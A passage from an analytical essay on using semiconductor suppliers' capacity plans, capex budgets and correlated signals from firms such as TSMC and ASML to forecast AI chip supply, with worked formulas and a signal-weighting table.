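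Deliberately biased forecasts can still be useful to a forecaster. Hilary, Hsu and Wang (2013) argue that users can get more information from forecasts with consistent errors than from forecasts that are closer on average but erratic, because a consistent error is easy to correct. TSMC's January forecasts of its total sales had log errors of about −0.05, −0.08 and −0.10 in 2024, 2025 and 2026 (using the latest estimate for 2026). A forecaster could reasonably add 8% to such a forecast while the boom lasts. TSMC's forecasts of AI revenue had errors of −0.69 in 2024 and +0.17 in 2025, so no fixed correction would have worked for both years.

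### Why agreement among suppliers is weak confirmation

In 2026 TSMC, ASML, Micron and GE Vernova all reported very strong demand. Their AI orders mostly start with the same few hyperscalers and labs. In January 2026, for example, TSMC told investors that cloud companies were contacting it directly to ask for capacity. The four reports are therefore not separate confirmations of the AI boom, because if the hyperscalers and labs are wrong about AI, all four suppliers will be wrong too.

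Statistics gives a simple way to measure how much the extra sources help. Suppose there are n sources, each with an error variance of σ², and the correlation between any two errors is ρ. The variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) / n

For m independent sources it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent sources:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Five sources with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to 5/(1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent sources. If each has a typical log error of 0.4, averaging all five reduces the error only to 0.37, compared with 0.18 if they were independent. Even a hundred suppliers would be equivalent to no more than 1.25 independent sources. Two sources with a correlation of 0.2 would be equivalent to 1.7, so a forecaster learns more from adding one meter reading or customer survey than from adding a dozen suppliers.

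The correlation of 0.8 is an assumption, and a few years of one boom are too little data to estimate it. Even with a correlation of 0.5, five suppliers would provide only as much evidence as 1.7 independent sources.

Suppliers can also share an error by repeating the same number. TrendForce's *TSMC Unfazed by NVIDIA GPU Curbs in China* (2025) reports that Wei said in October 2025 that the number of tokens AI systems process was "almost doubling every three months." That is about 16-fold growth a year, the same rate that UUNET's chief operating officer claimed for internet usage in 2000. Token use may have grown that fast for a while, as internet traffic once did. But a forecaster should find out who counted the tokens before treating the claim as TSMC's own evidence.

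Disagreement between suppliers can be more useful than agreement because forecasters then have to look for the reason. In October 2024, for example, ASML reported weak bookings while TSMC reported strong AI sales.

### A procedure for using suppliers' plans

A forecaster should first choose a specific quantity and date, such as the number of AI chips made in 2029, and estimate it from recent growth. The forecaster can then use capacity plans to adjust that estimate. The most useful plans have lead times that match that date, so TSMC's 2027 budget is relevant to chips made in 2029, but a turbine reservation for 2031 is not.

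The next step is to ask who loses money if the plan is wrong. Commitments that are expensive to abandon deserve the most weight. If a customer has covered the supplier's risk, the commitment is evidence of what the customer believes.

| Signal | Weight | Change that should move an estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Orders for machines, and factories with opening dates | High | A supplier moves several dates in the same direction |
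| Customers' deposits and take-or-pay contracts | High, as evidence about the customer | Customers prepay a larger share, or give up deposits |
| Labs paying extra for short-term computing | High for the next year | The extra cost disappears |
| Annual capex budget | Medium | The budget departs from its usual share of revenue |
| Consensus estimate | Low once the company has given guidance | Analysts revise it between reporting seasons |
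| Slot reservations and requests to utilities | Low | Customers convert or drop them much faster than before |
| Undated promises, market-size forecasts and orders the supplier finances | Very low | None until a customer puts its own money at risk |

TSMC's October 2026 announcements included both strong and weak signals. Zhang reports that TSMC added a 3-nanometer factory in Tainan, Taiwan, with mass production planned for the first half of 2028. TSMC also said it was considering Texas as a site. The Tainan factory has a place, a product and a date, so it should slightly raise estimates of chip supply in 2028 and 2029. The interest in Texas shouldn't change those estimates yet.

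A forecaster also shouldn't take an unchanged company forecast as evidence that demand hasn't changed, because companies often revise long-term forecasts on a schedule. In October 2025 TSMC kept its forecast of mid-40s percent annual growth in AI revenue, and Wei hinted that growth could be higher. Three months later the company raised the forecast by more than ten percentage points.

Only the unexpected part of a capex budget provides new information. Suppose TSMC says in January 2027 that it expects sales of $220 billion that year. If capex is expected to be 35% of revenue, a budget of $77 billion would add almost no information to the sales forecast. A budget of $95 billion would be 43% of revenue, or 0.21 above the expected amount on the log scale. Before using that excess as evidence, the forecaster should subtract any part that comes from higher tool prices, since that part buys no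 extra capacity.

If none of it does, the size of the adjustment depends on how reliable the signal is. Suppose the forecaster's own estimate of AI chips in 2029 has a log standard deviation of 0.3, and the budget is a signal with an error of 0.4. The usual formula for combining the two gives the budget a weight of

0.3² / (0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.36

The estimate should then rise by 0.36 × 0.21, or about 8%. If ASML raised its plans by the same unexpected amount and its error had a correlation of 0.8 with TSMC's, the total increase would grow from 7.9% to 8.4%. If the two errors were independent, the total would be 11.8%. A forecaster should therefore group signals that come from the same customers before counting them.

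Cuts need the same treatment, plus a check on which products they affect. A chipmaker may delay machines because phones are selling badly, as some did in 2024. A stronger warning would be several AI customers giving up deposits, postponing memory they had agreed to buy, or trying to rent out spare computing power in the same few months. In a shortage, buyers have little reason to do any of this unless their own demand has weakened or they can't pay.

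Physical limits should be combined by taking the lowest, not the average. If in a given year foundries could supply chips for 100 gigawatts of data centers, memory makers could supply enough for 80 and power companies could connect 60, the world could run about 60 gigawatts, not the average of 80. A forecaster should find the scarcest input and estimate how much its supplier could raise output without a new factory, as TSMC did in 2026.
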